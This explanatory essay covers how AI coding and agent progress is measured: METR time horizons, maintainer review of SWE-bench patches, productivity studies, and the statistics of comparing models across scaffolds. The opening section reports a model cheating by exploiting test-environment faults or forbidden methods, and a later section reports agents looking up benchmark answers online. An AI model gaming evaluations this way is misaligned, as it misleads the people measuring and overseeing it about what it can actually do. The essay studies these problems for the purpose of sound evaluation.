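Cheating is especially damaging to METR's time horizons because the estimate for a strong model depends on a few very long tasks. METR counts a run as cheating if the model does better by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using an approach the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

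| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The weights, the scaffold and the runs were the same each time. If the cheating runs on long tasks count as successes, the fitted success rate barely drops across the task lengths METR tested, so the curve reaches 50% only far beyond the longest task. Leaving these runs out removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the range in the second row is so wide.

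None of the three rules is right. The first figure may be too low, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. The third rule gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement, and it judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Testers can get a better measurement by correcting the faulty tasks and running them again. Until then, it is most honest to publish the result under each rule.

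METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and a task's wording influence how often a model cheats. The same model might therefore score differently in two scaffolds because one discourages cheating more effectively.

The long-term rise is large even at Sol's lowest plausible horizon of five hours, which is about 85 times the 3.5 minutes that METR measured for GPT-4. Sol's position among recent models is much less certain. Its estimated horizon of 11.3 hours is about twice METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, but the ranges for the two models overlap.

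### What project maintainers would accept

A fair test can still miss much of what makes a repair useful. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers, people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 patches for three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

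The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. The patches included 47 of the original human repairs, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had accepted all of them at the time. Opinions about code evidently vary, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for this variation.

After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24.2 points lower than test scores. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem.

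The gap between passing tests and being accepted matters for judging progress only if it changes from one generation of models to the next. Passing patches rose from 30 of 95 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about 28 percentage points a year. METR estimates that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, so roughly 18 points a year would remain, about two thirds of the apparent gain. That figure is shaky because the 9.6 has a standard error of 5.5 points and shrinks to 4.1 if the analysis includes only models that led the field when they came out. For scikit-learn, one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

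The type of failure also changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the fault. Acceptance hardly rose from 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, which hid the progress between them, because many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

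The maintainers also reviewed the 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept on only one of those tasks. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's audit. One reason may be that the failing patches came from older models and were often simply wrong. Another is that maintainers apply a stricter standard, so they might not merge a patch even if it meets the description.

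METR does not claim that the models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt in one scaffold, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the work. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. If so, SWE-bench might understate the contribution of a scaffold that supplies a project's style rules and a round of review, because such a scaffold could raise the score only a little but lead people to use many more of the patches.

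### Whether people get more done

A controlled experiment can measure productivity without a benchmark by comparing how quickly people work with and without AI. METR's early-2025 study found that open-source developers were slower when they used AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified unaided. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as a productivity gain. But the study used models far behind current ones, so it provides little evidence about whether people have benefited from the progress since then.

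Evidence on newer models is less controlled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. Its main conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and is confident that faster growth in computation did not cause it.

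Even a factor of 1.3 would contradict the plateau claim. Outsiders can't check the figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also cautions that the underlying index may exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to mark. Employees guessed that their speed had increased as much as twelvefold. METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

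### Work with no published answer

The best protection against contamination is to use tasks whose solutions nobody had published when the model was trained. A company's unpublished research comes close to meeting this condition. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

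Memorised fixes are an unlikely explanation for these gains. But the gains can't all be credited to the model, because OpenAI compared whole systems in use, and its researchers were also using agents much more heavily. The median researcher's daily use, measured at list prices, rose by 62% in the last month alone. The average also combines kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

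ARC-AGI-3 separates the model from the scaffold better, because the 62-point rise in the Standard harness came on unpublished games. A model might have learned from the public games what such puzzles tend to look like, but it couldn't have memorised solutions to games it hadn't seen.

Both results support real progress, but models do worse on practical work than benchmarks suggest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an update to METR's chart from 20 November, with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) repeats a report that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. By contrast, OpenAI's agents failed more than half the time on research tasks of two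 to four hours.

The technology writer Ramez Naam stresses this difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a program can mark, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on messy real work. He adds that at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's trend would predict. The two measurements use different tasks and different standards of success, so they needn't agree. His argument is a strong reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast for ordinary work, but it doesn't imply that models have stalled, and he calls their abilities impressive.

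The judgement tasks in METR's update give him some further support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new measurements as evidence of fast progress that is becoming harder to measure. In one task, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There is no answer key for a good new test, so neither memory nor a flaw in an automatic marker could have helped. This also leaves reinforcement learning with much less to train on than in mathematics or programming.

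## Planning a comparison: runs, cost and error

A tester with a few thousand dollars can check whether a new model is better than an older one and how much of the gain depends on the scaffold. The result is useful only if the tester decides in advance what the score will be used for and how large a difference would count as a gain.

### Choosing a scaffold to suit the question

To follow progress from one model to the next, the tester should use one scaffold for every model and keep its version and limits unchanged. A company deciding what to buy should test each model in the scaffold its staff would use, at the reasoning setting it would pay for. To estimate the most a model can do, the tester can try several scaffolds and use the best result.

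When a tester tries several scaffolds and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. The tester can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on practice tasks and then running only that scaffold on the test tasks, as METR does. The tester should also try the same number of scaffolds with each model.

A fixed scaffold should be plain but include everything the model needs. Sukhareva (2026), in *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM*, describes a developer who tried to reproduce a Qwen model's published score of 53.5% on SWE-bench Pro. The model scored about 28% with only a shell and 50.7% with an added tool for editing files. A model may also need access to its earlier reasoning. Moonshot AI warns that the output of its K3 model may become highly unstable if the scaffold doesn't return all of that reasoning (Kimi, 2026), though a plain loop is enough to return it.

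### Four systems, three runs each

The smallest useful design has an older and a newer model, each in a minimal and a native scaffold. Each of the four systems attempts the same tasks three times. If the two models come from different developers, the tester needs to run each model in both native scaffolds as well as the minimal one, which makes six systems.

In their position paper, Zhang and colleagues recommend using the same task order, computing environment, marking script, model settings and stopping rules throughout. The models can also change during a test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some providers replace the weights behind a model's name without notice, and that resellers may supply a compressed version. It is therefore safer to run all four systems in the same week and through the same provider.

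Every system should have the same budget per task, set high enough that few runs reach it. For version 4.0 of its benchmark, Terminal-Bench first ran the tasks with plenty of time and computing power, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. A tester can set limits the same way with a pilot on 20 tasks. The tester should also record how much each system uses, because equal limits don't guarantee equal use.

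The tasks should be hard enough that the new model fails some and easy enough that the old one solves some. SWE-bench Verified no longer suits the strongest models, but it is convenient for estimating a budget because Vals AI has published the cost per task for many of those models. The table below shows what it would cost to compare Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| System | Cost per task | Three runs of 500 tasks |
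|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent | $1.05 | $1,575 |
| Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | $1.05 (assumed) | $1,575 |
| Opus 4.8 in mini-SWE-agent | $1.92 | $2,880 |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | $0.67 | $1,005 |
| Total | | $7,035 |

The assumed price is probably too high, since Claude Code was much cheaper than mini-SWE-agent for Opus 4.8. At these prices, the 20-task pilot would cost about $94. The cost of a full comparison depends heavily on the model. Three runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash in mini-SWE-agent would cost about $15, while three runs of Mistral Medium 3.5 would cost $6,000. The 1,500 attempts by Opus 4.8 in mini-SWE-agent would take about ten days if they ran one after another, but running many tasks in parallel avoids this delay.

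If money is short, the tester should cut the number of runs per task before the number of tasks. Trying 500 tasks once gives a more precise average than trying 167 tasks three times, though both take about 500 attempts. Repeated runs are still worth doing if the tester can afford them, because they show how much a score varies when the setup stays the same.

### How large a difference has to be

If a system solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is

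√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The standard error of a score measures how much the score would typically vary with another set of similar tasks. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, it is 1.8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, about 2.5 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5 points. If a new model scores 84% and the old one 80%, the difference could therefore be due to chance.

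But the two models attempt the same tasks, and both usually solve the easy ones and fail the hardest. Only the tasks on which they disagree affect the difference. If the new model alone solves *b* tasks and the old model alone solves *c*, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

Vals AI publishes totals rather than results for each task, so the example below uses invented numbers.

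| | 500 tasks | 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve | 385 | 35 |
| Only the new model solves | 35 | 3 |
| Only the old model solves | 15 | 1 |
| Neither solves | 65 | 6 |
| New model's lead | 4.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 95% margin without pairing | 4.8 points | 15.8 points |
| 95% margin with pairing | 2.7 points | 8.6 points |

Pairing makes the four-point lead convincing with 500 tasks, but not with 45, the size of CORE-Bench Hard. With 45 tasks, the lead comes from only four disagreements, and even the paired margin is almost twice as large as the lead, though the formula is only approximate with so few disagreements. At 80%, a score on 45 tasks has a standard error of 6.0 points, so the difference between two independent scores has a margin of 16.5 points.

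Repeated runs narrow the margin when luck causes many of the disagreements. Suppose a model always solves 350 of the 500 tasks, never solves 50, and solves each of the other 100 half the time. Two runs of this model would disagree on about 50 tasks, as many as the two models in the table. The paired margin between two single runs would be 2.8 points, and comparing two averages of three runs each would reduce it to 1.6. The tester should average the runs of each task before calculating the error, because treating three attempts at 500 tasks as 1,500 separate tasks would make the margin look smaller than it is.

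The interaction is harder to measure because it is a difference between two differences and contains the error of all four scores. If each score is 80% on 500 tasks, the interaction's margin of error without pairing is about 7 points. In the earlier CORE-Bench example with the two Sonnet models, the margin is about 28 points, or 13 tasks, so the three-task interaction could easily be chance.

### Faults that look like scaffold effects

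The margin of error accounts for chance but not for mistakes in running the test. If a model does worse in one scaffold, the tester should check how its failed runs ended before blaming the scaffold's design.

If a slow scaffold reaches the time limit, the transcript stops in the middle of the work. Terminal-Bench (2026) found eight tasks with too little time or too few computing resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Version 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and leading models rarely or never run out of time.

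The transcript may show a correct command that the scaffold couldn't read because of its format. Terminus 2, Terminal-Bench's own scaffold, takes replies in a structured format called JSON. If a reply is invalid, the model gets a warning and another try, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page. A scaffold without that second try could score lower with the same model. Changes at a provider can cause similar failures. When OpenAI stopped accepting one setting for o3 and o4-mini, several of the scaffolds in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* broke.

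A reply that stops mid-sentence has probably reached its token limit. Terminal-Bench attributes most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 to such limits and to refusals.

Other faults raise scores. When the HAL team searched its transcripts, it found that one customer-service scaffold had leaked benchmark data to the model. The team discarded the results, though it had already paid for the runs. The transcripts also showed agents looking up a benchmark's answers online.

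A scaffold can even do the work that the benchmark is supposed to test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which models collect trade records through an unreliable connection. Kimi and Claude models both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold handled the retries, duplicates and submission, and the grader checked the form of the answer instead of the data. When the researchers gave those jobs to the models and checked the data, scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Running a simple script in place of the model is a cheap way to find this problem.

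A fault or a setting can also reverse the ranking of two scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in Terminus 2 and 57.3% in Codex, while Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard lists 78.2% in Terminus 2 and 83.4% in Codex. The two Terminus 2 scores are close, so the problem is probably in how one of the testers ran Codex. Vals AI's Codex runs averaged under three and a half minutes, less than half as long as its Terminus 2 runs. A lower reasoning setting or early stopping could explain this, and the transcripts would show which.

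The most useful tasks to read are those on which two systems disagree. The example above has 50, few enough for one person to read. Reading some successful runs can also reveal copied answers. After correcting a fault, the tester should rerun the affected tasks in all four systems instead of just discarding the crashed runs.

### More tasks or more scaffolds

A tester with money left over could add tasks or add a third scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied this choice using almost 30,000 runs on HAL's nine benchmarks. They estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

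*R* = *V<sub>m</sub>*/(*V<sub>m</sub>* + *V<sub>mt</sub>*/*t* + *V<sub>ms</sub>*/*s* + *V<sub>e</sub>*/(*ts*)),

where *t* is the number of tasks and *s* the number of scaffolds. *V<sub>m</sub>* is the variance from lasting differences between models. *V<sub>mt</sub>* and *V<sub>ms</sub>* measure how much a model's advantage changes between tasks and between scaffolds, and *V<sub>e</sub>* is the remaining variation. More tasks shrink every source of error except *V<sub>ms</sub>*/*s*, which shrinks only if the tester adds scaffolds.

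For example, if the four variances are 1, 2, 0.5 and 3.3, in the order listed above, 50 tasks in one scaffold give a reliability of 0.62. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67. Running 25 tasks in each of two scaffolds also takes 50 attempts, but gives 0.72.

The real benchmarks follow this pattern. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete systems, but only between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models inside them. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

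These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. They also depend on which models a benchmark includes. CORE-Bench Hard had the highest agreement between scaffolds, at 0.85, even though the four Claude models discussed earlier ranked differently when the scaffold changed. This is possible because Hardy and colleagues' data cover 34 models and settings on that benchmark, and a scaffold can reorder models with similar scores while still separating strong models from weak ones.

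Running more tasks is still the right way to check whether a four-point lead is real in one scaffold, but testing more scaffolds is a better way to find out whether the lead comes from the model. A claim that the model is better at agent work in general is best tested on several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

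### What a published score should disclose

Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page lists each result under both the model and its scaffold, which is the minimum. Zhang and colleagues' position paper proposes a "Harness Card" with seven headings, from the computing environment and tools to the handling of memory, retries, checks and permissions. To judge a claimed gain, a reader needs most of that and some facts about the test itself:

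- the exact model and its reasoning setting
- the scaffold and its version, including its tools and how it handles memory and errors
- the limits on time, tokens and steps
- the number of runs, the margin of error, and whether the score is an average or the best run
- the version of the tasks, whether the model had internet access, and how crashes, refusals and cheating counted
- the tokens and money spent per task
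- the result for each task, so that others can make paired comparisons

Some releases report most of their test settings. According to the notes in *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Claude Mythos Preview's 82% on that test came from five attempts at each of 89 tasks, using the Terminus 2 scaffold at maximum effort. The notes also list the machine resources, the time limits, and the token limits of one million per task and 32,000 per reply.

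Kimi K3's launch post discloses less about its score of 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It names the scaffold, Kimi Code, and gives the reasoning setting (maximum) and the sampling settings. For this test, it doesn't give the scaffold's version, the time limit, the number of runs or the margin of error. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so one run could produce 87.6% or 88.8% but not 88.3%. Five runs would fit, with 393 successes in 445 attempts.

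Sukhareva reports that Artificial Analysis measured 85.0% for the same model in its own setup. The 3.3-point gap is about three tasks. For two independent single runs, the margin of error would be about 10 points. Repeated runs and shared tasks would narrow that margin, but an outsider can't calculate by how much without the results for each task. The gap is therefore weak evidence that Kimi Code makes K3 better.

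Vals AI got 80.9% for K3 in Terminus 2. According to Kimi's footnotes, Artificial Analysis also used Terminus 2 to run two Claude models. If Artificial Analysis used it for K3 too, two testers got scores 4.1 points apart with the same model and scaffold. That gap is larger than the one between Kimi Code and Artificial Analysis's setup. On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, K3 scored 67.5% in Kimi Code and 67.3% in mini-SWE-agent.

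The choice of scaffold also affects how K3 compares with its rivals. Kimi ran K3 in its native scaffold and compared it with each other model's best published score in any scaffold, while Vals AI ran all three models below in Terminus 2.

| Tester | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 88.3% (Kimi Code) | 84.6% (Terminus 2) | 88.8% (Codex) |
| Vals AI | 80.9% (Terminus 2) | 80.5% (Terminus 2) | 85.8% (Terminus 2) |

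K3 leads Fable 5 by 3.7 points in Kimi's figures and by 0.4 in Vals AI's. It trails Sol by half a point in Kimi's figures and by almost five points in Vals AI's. Kimi's row is closer to what a buyer needs, although Fable 5 isn't in its native scaffold there. Vals AI's row is better evidence for judging the models themselves, but it covers only one scaffold.
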